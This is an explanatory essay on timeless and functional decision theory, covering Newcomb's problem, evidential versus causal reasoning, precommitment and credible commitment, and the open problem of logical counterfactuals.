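# Timeless Decision Theory and Commitments That Hold Across Simulations

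## Newcomb's problem and what it means to commit in advance

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and values. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) proposed a rule meant to handle situations in which another party can predict the agent's choice. Under this rule, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of the calculation it runs, wherever that calculation takes place. Defenders of the rule conclude that such an agent will act as if it had committed in advance, without needing to do so, and that its copies and any simulations of it will make the same choice. This conclusion grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes that philosophers have debated since 1969, and the work of economists in the 1950s on why people sometimes gain by limiting their own options.

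### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, devised Newcomb's problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

The contents of box B depend on a predictor, a being or process that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. The predictor put the million in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left box B empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The predictor has now gone away, and nothing can change the contents. The agent knows all of this.

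Martin Gardner gave most of his March 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick, who required only that the agent have "enormous confidence" in the predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which sets out a successor to timeless decision theory, specifies that the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The agent's two choices and the predictor's two possible predictions give four possible results.

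| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If it takes only box B, the predictor very probably foresaw that, so box B is full with probability 0.99. The expected value of one-boxing is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

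If it takes both, the predictor very probably foresaw that instead, and box B is full with probability only 0.01. The expected value of two-boxing is

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

One-boxing comes out ahead by $979,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure, which is a slip.)

One-boxing has the higher expected value even if the predictor is much less accurate than this. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, and assume it is the same for both kinds of chooser. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 × p + $1,001,000 × (1 − p). The two are equal when 2,000,000 × p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005, so any accuracy above 50.05% favors one-boxing. In general, the cutoff is one half plus half the ratio of the visible sum to the hidden one. Many of Gardner's readers found the same figure and thought it settled the problem. Nozick pointed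 out that they were assuming every extra dollar is worth as much as the last. The cutoff is different for someone who values a second half-million less than the first.

Now suppose the agent holds the contents of box B fixed. Its choice can't change what is in the box, so the probability q that the box is full is the same for both options. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000, whatever the value of q.

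Philosophers call this second line of reasoning the dominance argument. One option dominates another if it gives a better result in every state of the world, and here the states are "box B is full" and "box B is empty". Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with a friend who can see into box B from behind but cannot signal to the agent. If she wants the agent to leave with as much money as possible, she hopes it will take both boxes, whether she sees a million dollars or nothing.

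### Evidential and causal decision theory

Each calculation belongs to a general theory. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Under causal decision theory, the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The two theories usually lead to the same choice, because acts that are good news usually also cause good results.

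The difference shows up in a single term. Let K stand for a state of affairs that the agent's act cannot influence, such as box B's being full. To evaluate an act A, both theorists multiply the value of "A in state K" by a probability and add up the results over all the states:

- Evidential value of A = sum over K of P(K given A) × value of A in K
- Causal value of A = sum over K of P(K) × value of A in K

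The second formula is the philosopher David Lewis's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents it. An evidential theorist takes the probability of a full box to be 0.01 when evaluating two-boxing and 0.99 when evaluating one-boxing, while a causal theorist uses the same probability for both.

Dominance reasoning is sound only when the states do not depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so decides not to study. His mistake is that studying changes his chance of passing. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of box B are strongly correlated with the agent's choice but not caused by it, and the dispute is about what "depend" should mean.

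Nozick thought that correlation was not enough to set dominance aside, and he illustrated this with an example. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency toward scholarship. T had neither the gene nor the tendency. The man would somewhat prefer graduate school to a career in baseball. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the man's choice has no effect on who his father was. Yet the evidential formula, applied directly, seems to recommend baseball.

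This is a difficulty for anyone who one-boxes on evidential grounds, but, as Nozick noted, it does not settle Newcomb's problem. Someone who argues from the disease case to Newcomb's problem still has to explain why the latter seems much less clear, since whatever accounts for that might also be a reason to decide the two cases differently. One possible explanation, which Yudkowsky and Soares later built on, is that a predictor reasons about the agent's decision and a gene does not.

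Opinion on Newcomb's problem has never converged. Gardner reported through Nozick that, of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favored one box and 37 favored two. Most of the rest held that the conditions were impossible or that no such predictor could exist, and five proposed ways to cheat. Professional philosophers lean the other way, with 39% choosing both boxes and 31% choosing one in a 2020 survey. Most two-boxers expect to leave with only $1,000. They think that taking both boxes is right anyway, and that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people.

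### Choosing before the predictor does

Much of the disagreement between causal and evidential theorists disappears if the agent can irrevocably commit to taking only box B before the predictor makes its forecast. The commitment is then one of the causes of the forecast, so both theorists make the same calculation. As Yudkowsky notes, all decision theories favor making the commitment in this case.

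These figures put the causal decision theorist in a strange position. Before the forecast, a causal agent that expects to two-box otherwise should pay up to $979,000 for a device that forces it to take one box, assuming the predictor is as accurate about bound agents as about free ones. After the forecast, the same agent should pay up to $1,000 to get out of the device. The only change is that its actions can no longer affect the forecast. Its values are the same, and it has learned nothing it did not expect to learn.

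Some of the readers who wrote to Gardner said that if the predictor was still watching, they would try to settle on one box, and a few hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor. An accurate predictor will foresee both the resolution and the agent's expectation of abandoning it. Another reader, Robert Heppe of Virginia, held that the timing did not matter, because the situation "is isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly." If Heppe was right, nobody needs a device for committing in advance. Nozick replied that Heppe still had to explain why the original case seems less clear than the open one.

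Causal theorists can put their view less extremely by distinguishing between preparing and acting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this distinction, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though the act of one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. On this view, commitment is valuable, but all of its value lies in the preparation.

### Precommitment and credible commitment

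A precommitment is a step taken in advance that makes a later choice certain or much more likely. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) described how a person can precommit by either removing the unwanted option or arranging a penalty for choosing it. His epigraph comes from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus has his crew tie him up and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz also gave everyday examples. People joined Christmas Clubs, a kind of savings plan, despite the poor return, and he had his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, which meant giving up interest he could have used.

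Strotz wrote about people whose preferences shift as a date gets closer, so that a plan to start saving next month turns into a plan to start the month after. He thought that such a person, if unable to precommit, should give up on the ideal plan and pick the best plan he will actually follow. He also argued that people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want and what chances will come up, and they will give something up to keep their options open. Unlike Strotz's saver, an agent facing Newcomb's problem wants the same thing throughout, which is as much money as possible, but it still has a reason to bind itself in advance.

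The other main use of precommitment is to change what somebody else does. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this use in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he observed that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows that he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He really would refuse to pay more, so the seller can either take the $16,000 or keep the house.

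The buyer's bet gives him a credible commitment, one that the other party has good reason to believe he will carry out, but only if the seller sees the bet and it is hard to undo. If the seller doesn't see it, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. Schelling noticed that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, in which case the bargaining starts again among all three.

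An ordinary loan works on the same principle. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A borrower whom nobody could sue would have trouble finding a lender, so borrowers accept the risk of a lawsuit to make their promise to repay believable.

### Why costly threats and promises are hard to believe

A threat is easy to believe when carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest, as may be the case when a shopkeeper warns that he will match a competitor's price cut. It is harder to make a credible threat to do something that would hurt oneself. Schelling's examples include a driver who threatens to hit any car that does not give way and a union that threatens an expensive strike over a few cents an hour. He also had massive retaliation in mind.

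A driver threatens a collision so that the other driver will yield. If she yields, he has nothing to carry out. If she does not, the threat has already failed and a collision would only add damage to his own car, so he has every reason to brake. She can work this out in advance, so she does not yield. He needs a way to make the collision certain if she stays in the road, and to let her know that it is certain. She would then probably yield, and he would not have to carry out the threat.

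Promises fail in the same way, and the failure can leave both sides worse off. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go, and a prisoner who would gladly promise never to inform on him. Both know that the prisoner will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free, so the promise is worthless, and they may search desperately for a way to make it binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner commit, in front of his captor, an act that the captor could use to blackmail him. Unlike the driver's threat, which never has to be carried out if it works, a successful promise still has to be kept after the promiser has what he wanted.

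Newcomb's problem is structured much like the kidnapping. The predictor fills box B only if it expects the agent to leave $1,000 behind, and when the time comes to choose, a causal decision theorist sees no reason to leave it. But a captor has to guess his prisoner's intentions, while the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, which Yudkowsky and Soares suggest could be a mental picture, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If the agent would leave the $1,000, the predictor can find that out even if the agent has not bound itself in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore hold that an agent can take one box "without need for precommitments". Whether they are right depends on whether a way of choosing can replace a binding device and, where the predictor's model is a simulation of the agent, whether that way of choosing binds the simulation too.

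## How timeless decision theory chooses

To take one box without a binding device, an agent needs some reason to think that box B will be full if it leaves the $1,000 behind. Causal decision theory gives no such reason. Evidential decision theory gives one, but it seems to apply just as well when the correlation comes from a gene as when it comes from a predictor. Yudkowsky kept causal reasoning but changed the model of the world that the agent applies it to. His model includes facts about what calculations produce, including the agent's own decision.

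### Two calculators

Yudkowsky started from causal diagrams, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another stands for a direct causal influence. Each node also has its own background factors, which must be independent of the other nodes' background factors for the method to work. So if neither of two variables affects the other, then once you know all the causes they share, you learn nothing more about one from the value of the other. Statisticians say that the shared causes "screen off" each variable from the other.

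For example, suppose someone rolls a die, writes down the result and sends sealed copies to Mongolia and Neptune. A helper at each place rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. The two sums are correlated: if the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number in the envelope is at least 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. But if you have already looked in an envelope, you can't infer anything more about the sum on Neptune from the sum in Mongolia.

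Now suppose the helpers are replaced with two calculators, each about to work out 678 × 987. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and are sure they work. You haven't done the multiplication yourself, but a reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. Since you know every physical cause that the calculators share, their displays are independent in an ordinary causal diagram. You would then assign a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to the calculator in Mongolia showing 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168.

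Yudkowsky points out that you might gladly pay $1 for a ticket worth $10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186, and $1 for a similar ticket on the calculator on Neptune showing 669,168. But you would not pay ten cents for a ticket worth $100 if both happen, even though it would be worth $25 if the two results were independent and so had a 1/4 probability of occurring together.

He fixes this by adding a node for the result of the multiplication itself, with arrows to both displays. This result belongs to an abstract computation, which is a fully specified calculation apart from any machine or brain that carries it out. ("Multiply by 987" does not qualify, because its result depends on the input.) You can't observe the new node directly, but you can learn its value from either display or from a third calculator. Once you know it, the only uncertainty left about the displays comes from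 accidents such as stray radiation, which affect each calculator independently.

Yudkowsky did not mean that a number reaches out and pushes the transistors. His claim was that our uncertainty about a calculation behaves like uncertainty about a cause, so a good model should treat it like one. Some statisticians would object that a product is a fixed number and has no probability. He answered with a choice between two gambles: being shot if the product is 669,186, or being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person with no time to multiply takes the first, and so acts on a degree of belief in 669,186 that is well below 15/16. (The product is in fact 669,186, so this would end badly, but it was still the better gamble.)

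### The agent's decision as a calculation

To apply this to Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky imagined Andy, whose mind runs on hardware that others can copy exactly. Andy arrives at 7:00, and the experimenters copy him and his surroundings. They play the copy a recording saying that box B is already either full or empty, and watch what the copy does. If the copy takes only box B, they put the million in that box. At 8:00 the original Andy hears the same recording and makes his choice.

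The original and the simulation are two instances of one abstract computation, meaning two physical carryings-out of it. Yudkowsky labeled them Andy8AM and AndySim. An observer who had examined Andy completely at 7:00 might still not know what he would choose, but would expect both instances to choose alike, as with the calculators. The model therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, which Yudkowsky called AndyPlatonic, with two chains of arrows leading from it:

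- Output of the computation → Andy's choice at 8:00 → Andy's winnings
- Output of the computation → the simulation's choice → contents of box B → Andy's winnings

Yudkowsky called this a timeless decision diagram. Anyone can use it to predict Andy's winnings without accepting his views about what Andy should do.

Yudkowsky contrasted timeless decision theory with the reasoning of Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games. When another player takes only box B, Bob confidently expects it to contain a million dollars. But on his own turn, he cuts every arrow leading into his act in his causal diagram and treats the contents of the box as independent of his choice. Yudkowsky objected that Bob was abandoning a model that had worked for everyone else. If the predictor simulates its players, Bob also has to imagine one computation giving two different outputs, which he already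 knows is as impossible as 678 × 987 being 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune.

This way of reasoning can cost a causal agent money even after it has decided to take both boxes. Suppose the predictor filled box B in 63 of the last 100 games, and a third button takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that pays $500 if box B is full. An agent that relies on this record values the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so it presses the button and almost certainly loses the $100. A more careful causal agent would first predict that it would take both boxes, conclude that box B was probably empty, and decline the bet. Yudkowsky granted this, so the example counts against careless causal agents more than against causal decision theory.

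### The rule, and what it gives in Newcomb's problem

Timeless decision theory adds a rule for choosing to the diagram. For each output that its decision computation might give, the agent supposes that the computation gives it and works out how good the result would be, counting every place where the computation runs. It then gives the output with the best expected result. In a blog post from 2009, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky wrote this as a formula, under which the agent picks the action A that maximizes

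sum over outcomes O of: utility of O × P(O would result if this computation yielded A).

To find the probability, the agent sets the node for its computation to A, recalculates every node reached by following the arrows from it, and leaves the other nodes unchanged.

If Andy supposes that his computation yields "one box", the simulation takes one box, box B is full and Andy leaves with $1,000,000. If he supposes that it yields "both boxes", the simulation takes both, box B is empty and he leaves with $1,000. The computation therefore yields "one box" in both instances.

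To model a predictor that is right 99% of the time, Yudkowsky drew an arrow from the node for Andy's computation to the prediction, with a 99% probability that the two match. The two options then have the same expected values as in the evidential calculation. He admitted that this arrow was "somewhat ad-hoc". A separate question is how approximate a predictor's reasoning can be before it no longer counts as running Andy's computation.

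The 2010 paper never gives the rule as a formal algorithm. Yudkowsky postponed the formal version because he wanted to add steps related to a test that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had proposed. In that test, an agent checks whether it would still prefer an option after deciding on it. The paper does not return to the additional steps.

A reader may wonder how a choice at 8:00 could settle what went into a box before then. Gardner's column made the problem clearer with another version of the puzzle, which Yudkowsky discusses. In this version, box B is transparent and holds a piece of paper with a large number on it. The player wins a million dollars if the number is prime, and the predictor chose a prime only if it expected the player to take one box. Gardner remarked that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime.

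Yudkowsky agreed, and added that if the player's decision is the fixed output of a fixed computation, no act of will can change it either. Yet we still say that people determine what they decide. He proposed asking what a decision determines, which can include the contents of the box, rather than what it changes. A causal decision theorist can accept these points about determinism and still hold that only what a decision causes matters for choice.

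### Why a gene is different from a predictor

Yudkowsky tested his theory on a case like Nozick's example of the inherited disease. A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study then finds that a gene, CGTA, makes people prone to both abscesses and chewing gum. The second study's mortality figures are as follows.

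| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

(The headline figures don't quite fit the table, since no mixture of 89% and 8% can average 90%, and no mixture of 99% and 11% can average 10%.)

Chewing gum helps everyone, but most chewers have the harmful gene, so chewing is evidence that one has it. If, for example, 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers have the gene, about 85% of chewers die, compared with about 15% of non-chewers. Someone who simply applies the evidential formula will therefore avoid gum.

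A timeless decision theorist asks what depends on the output of the decision computation. Being born with the gene doesn't depend on that output, so the gene's probability, p, stays the same whichever output the agent supposes. The risk of death is 0.89p + 0.08(1 − p) with gum and 0.99p + 0.11(1 − p) without it. Gum lowers the risk by 0.03 + 0.07p, which is positive for every p, so the agent chews gum.

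An evidential theorist could still ask why the theory treats a prediction, but not the gene, as depending on the decision. Yudkowsky approached this by asking how chewing gum could be correlated with the gene. If everyone reasoned causally, everyone would start chewing once the second study came out, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. So he supposed that people without the gene run one decision computation, E, which avoids gum on evidential grounds, while people with the gene run another, X, which chews it. The gene affects which computation a person runs but not what either computation yields.

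Louie doesn't know which group he belongs to. An evidential theorist in his place would think that if he avoided gum, he would probably lack the gene. But if Louie runs X, he can think this only by assuming that X yields "avoid gum" in him and "chew gum" in everyone else who runs it. Yudkowsky found the same mistake in Bob's reasoning about the boxes. If Louie instead supposes that X yields "avoid gum" in everyone who runs it, then the whole population avoids gum, avoiding it is no longer evidence about the gene, and more of the people who have the gene die.

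I find this explanation of the difference persuasive for the case as Yudkowsky fills it in, but a lot depends on the filling in.

If the gene worked differently, the diagram would have to change. When Yudkowsky and Soares formalized a similar case in 2017, with a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, they had to assume that the agent does not know its own preferences. They called the problem "badly confused" and advised philosophers to drop it.

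They offered a cleaner case instead, in which an agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a minute chance of making her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she will then need a $1,000 medical check-up. Suppose she follows evidential decision theory and believes that she nearly always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence that a ray had hit her, which would mean a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1 and her belief stays accurate. A causal or functional decision theorist treats the chance of a ray as the same whichever amount she takes, so she takes the $100.

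### The formula of functional decision theory

Functional decision theory, the 2017 successor, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote its rule in the same form as the causal one:

- **Causal:** CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- **Functional:** FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | do(F = a))

The symbols have the following meanings:

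- P is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in its model.
- G is a graph of how those variables depend on one another. For a causal theorist it contains only causal links, and for a functional theorist it contains logical and mathematical ones too.
- x is what the agent has observed, and OBS is the variable for its observations.
- ACT is the variable for what the agent physically does.
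- V is the value of the outcome, and E is the expected value.
- do is Pearl's operator. To apply it, the agent sets a variable by hand, cuts the arrows leading into it and recalculates whatever lies downstream.
- F is shorthand for a variable in the agent's model that represents the output of the functional rule itself, given P, G and x. The paper writes it out in full.

Under the definition of F, the agent consults a variable that stands for the result of that same consultation. This isn't circular, because the agent only needs a name for the result and does not need to know its value beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

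The formulas differ in where the agent intervenes. In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from ACT to box B, so setting ACT doesn't change the chance that the box is full. In the functional graph, arrows run from F to both the act and the prediction. Setting F to "one box" makes the box 99% likely to be full, and setting F to "both boxes" makes the box 99% likely to be empty. The formulas also treat observations differently, which matters when the agent can see into the box before choosing.

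Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between F and the prediction subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of each subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her notes depend on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. But if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not subjunctively dependent, because a green calculator in Paris would not have made the Tokyo one green.

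This lets Yudkowsky and Soares answer the dominance argument for taking both boxes. The causal theorist compares the two acts while holding the prediction fixed. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator gives 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum remains 7,336. If one instead holds fixed the match between act and prediction, one-boxing dominates. They conclude that each way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't be a neutral reason to prefer one theory.

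They also consider an agent who knows that she follows functional decision theory. She can be nearly certain that she will take one box, and so 99% sure that box B is full. They ask why she wouldn't then take the $1,000 in the other box as well, and answer that her confidence depends on her function yielding "one box". When she considers taking both boxes, she supposes that the function yields something else, in which case box B is probably empty.

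Much of this was already in the 2010 paper. The main additions are an explicit formula, the general notion of subjunctive dependence and the different treatment of observations. The philosopher James Joyce proved a theorem about when an agent's preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this theorem also covers functional decision theory, because it leaves open how an agent should imagine the results of its acts.

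### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

Both versions of the theory require the agent to consider what would happen if its computation gave each possible output. But a fixed computation has only one output. If it yields "one box", then "it yields both boxes" is false in the same way that "6,288 + 1,048 = 3,159" is false. A logical counterfactual is a supposition about what would follow if a fixed computation gave a different output.

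The agent can't use ordinary logic to decide which logical counterfactuals to believe, because anything follows from a contradiction. If the computation in fact yields "one box", then "if it yields 'both boxes', box B is empty" and "if it yields 'both boxes', box B is full" are both trivially true.

The "five-and-ten problem" shows how this could lead an agent astray. An agent chooses between $5 and $10 by looking for proofs about what each choice would earn. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the $10 would earn nothing. It takes the $5, and because it never takes the $10, the statement it proved is trivially true. The agent ends up with $5 less than it could have had, without making a logical error. *What are some concrete problems about logical counterfactuals?*, a question on an online forum, mentions one solution, which is to have the program immediately create a paradox if it ever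 discovers its own output. The replies list other cases that this solution does not settle.

Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote their formula with an operator called "true", which would update the agent's model to a scenario in which a given logical statement held. They could not say how to define this operator, so they required the graph G as an input instead. The formula therefore works only once someone has worked out which things depend on the agent's function. Pearl showed how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no comparable method for logical links, a gap they called perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), likewise wrote that a full specification would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

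Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless hold that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, without knowing whether it is. An agent also needs to handle only some logical counterfactuals, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's own function had a different output, and people seem to manage this fairly well.

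This reply is strongest for Newcomb's problem, where the forecast matches the choice by stipulation. It is weaker where the link is partial or disputed, because people's intuitions about such cases differ and there is no agreed standard for correcting them. The comparison with mathematicians is also imperfect, because they are usually unsure whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent that understands its own decision theory may be nearly certain what it will choose.

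In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky argued that every deterministic agent must imagine impossible worlds when it deliberates, because only one of its options can happen. He said that a causal agent in Andy's position imagines worlds it could already recognize as impossible, while a timeless agent imagines worlds it does not yet know to be impossible. He also claimed that only the timeless agent can test its predictions by trying another option. A timeless agent that takes both boxes once out of curiosity gets the $1,000 it expected, but a causal agent that expects box B to be empty and takes only that box out of curiosity finds a million dollars.

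Yudkowsky gave the causal theorist a good answer to this. On the causal view, the proper test is to have an outside force press the one-box button without the predictor foreseeing it. Box B would then be empty, as the causal agent expected. Each theory passes the test its defenders regard as fair, so experiments of this kind can't decide between them.

The agent could also avoid impossible suppositions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent should not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which could be true because some possible agents do choose A. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They objected that the agent would still have to imagine every predictor of its actual function responding as if that function had behaved differently.

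In Newcomb's problem, their reply seems less effective against Schwarz's version, because a predictor that examined a different kind of agent would have made a different forecast, for ordinary causal reasons. But the gum case is a problem for his suggestion, because the kind of agent who chews gum is usually the kind with the gene. Someone who reasons this way still has to decide which facts to vary along with the kind of agent and which to hold fixed.

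Others have tried to build the missing account or replace it. *Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tries to define a logical version of the do operator. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, which would bring the theory back toward evidential decision theory. Its author had not found a concrete way to make this work in every case.

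The same difficulty arises in recent work on learning agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that game theorists usually assume the other players' policies stay the same when one player departs from its own. That assumption can fail when the policies are functionally related. In the paper's framework, an agent that considers an action it would never take concludes that it must be in a different universe from the actual one. But the proposed equilibrium still depends on an agreed method of evaluating such departures, so the framework does not remove the need to choose one.

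Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, avoids logical counterfactuals by treating the agent's decision theory as an ordinary cause. In his causal model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's theory affects the prediction because a predictor might detect signs of that theory in the agent's eye movements, body language or neural activity. He then asks which theory a policymaker should promote across a population.

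Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction rises when everyone follows causal instead of evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory does better only if Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small sum to the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual amounts. If the predictor has the same accuracy p for both kinds of agent, Δ is 2p − 1, and evidential decision theory does better whenever p is above 0.5005. The evidential calculation gives the same cutoff, but this one doesn't assume anything impossible. However, the result is about which theory a policymaker should want people to follow. An agent already facing the boxes could accept it and still ask why it should leave the $1,000 behind.

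## Why the theory says no separate precommitment is needed

An agent facing the boxes can agree that one-boxers tend to leave richer and still ask why it should give up $1,000 now. Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2010 paper that even a causal agent favors one-boxing if it considers the problem early enough, and he argued that the agent's later change of mind is a defect in how it decides.

### The argument from precommitment

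The argument has three premises:

1. A causal agent that learns about the problem before the predictor makes its forecast will bind itself to take only box B, and will pay to do so if necessary.
2. The predictor is equally accurate about agents that bound themselves and agents that decide on the spot. An agent that takes only box B therefore gets the same result either way, apart from whatever it spent on binding itself.
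3. A rule is at fault if its users have to pay for a commitment, or struggle to keep one, when they would have done just as well by choosing the same act on the spot.

If all three are true, a sound rule leads an agent to take one box when the time comes, whether or not it prepared.

Nobody disputes the claim about what a causal agent would do beforehand. Yudkowsky also used it to show that, even by the causal theorist's own standards, Newcomb's problem differs from the case of the gene and the chewing gum. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had written in 1978 that the two kinds of problem have the same structure. But a causal agent that expects to be offered gum has no reason to bind itself to refuse, since refusing won't alter its genes.

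The claim about the predictor follows from the problem's setup. The predictor is accurate because it is good at working out what agents will do, and nothing in the problem limits this skill to agents that have bound themselves in advance. The claim that needing to bind oneself reveals a fault in the decision rule is much more controversial.

### Resolve and costly devices

Yudkowsky took part of his case from the philosopher Edward McClennen, who had studied a game between two players called Row and Column. Row moves first, and Row's payoff is listed first in each pair in the table.

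| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Row does, Column gets one more point by playing U. Row can see this, so Row expects U and plays D, which gives Row 2 points instead of 1. Both players end up with 2, although Row could have had 4 and Column 3. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, Row would have no reason to play D if Row could count on No-U, because Row would then get 4 from No-D and only 3 from D. McClennen concluded that Column's own habit of maximizing causes the problem.

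Column could use a device that rules out U. Even if the device lowers Column's payoff from 3 to 2.8, it is worth using, since Column would otherwise get 2. But a Column who could resolve to play No-U, and then do so, would get the full 3. McClennen called such an agent a resolute chooser. He contrasted it with a "sophisticated" chooser, who foresees that he will want to abandon his plan and makes sure he can't, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. Sophisticated choosers tend to do worse because binding themselves lowers their payoff.

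A resolution helps Column only if Row knows about it. If Column privately resolves to play No-U and Row plays D anyway, Column gets 1, the worst result. Yudkowsky noted that Column would be wiser to resolve to play No-U only if Row plays No-D. Row would then get 4 from No-D and 2 from D, and Column would risk nothing by keeping the resolution even if Row did not believe it.

A person can also need resolve when no other player is involved. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. This pattern is the Allais paradox, and Yudkowsky showed how to make money from it. In his game, someone rolls a hundred-sided die at noon and ends the game if it shows more than 34. If the game continues, the setting of a switch at 12:05 determines the prize. Y pays $2,400, and X pays $2,500 unless a 34-sided die shows 34.

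Before noon, the player compares a 33% chance with a 34% chance, so she pays a penny to move the switch from Y to X. If the game continues after the first roll, she compares a 33/34 chance with a certainty, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to Y, which leaves her two cents poorer with the switch where it started.

This player lacks dynamic consistency, which means that when the time comes, she no longer wants to do what she earlier wanted herself to do. She could stick to her earlier choice through resolve, but Yudkowsky thought it better still to decide by a rule that gives the same answer before and after noon, so that she has no temptation to resist.

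### Whether the causal agent really changes its mind

A causal theorist can deny that Newcomb's problem reveals any such inconsistency. The player with the switch reverses her preference between two gambles, but a causal agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 throughout, just as Column always prefers 4 to 3. The agent binds itself to influence the predictor, which binding can no longer do once the predictor has acted. Early and late decisions have different effects, so it isn't odd for the agent to make them differently.

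Yudkowsky replied with a test for when an agent may use this excuse. He called a problem time-invariant if the result of performing a given act at a given time doesn't depend on when the agent decided to perform it. McClennen's game may not be time-invariant, because Row may be unable to tell what Column will do unless Column buys a visible device. Newcomb's problem is time-invariant, because agents that settled on one box last week do no better than agents that settled on it a moment ago. Yudkowsky held that an agent is dynamically inconsistent if its choice in a time-invariant problem depends on when it decides.

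The causal theorist will object that the early deciders *caused* the million to be there, while the late deciders merely received it. Yudkowsky admitted that his test "only thinly conceals the root of the disagreement". The test compares results without considering how they came about, which a causal theorist thinks is a mistake.

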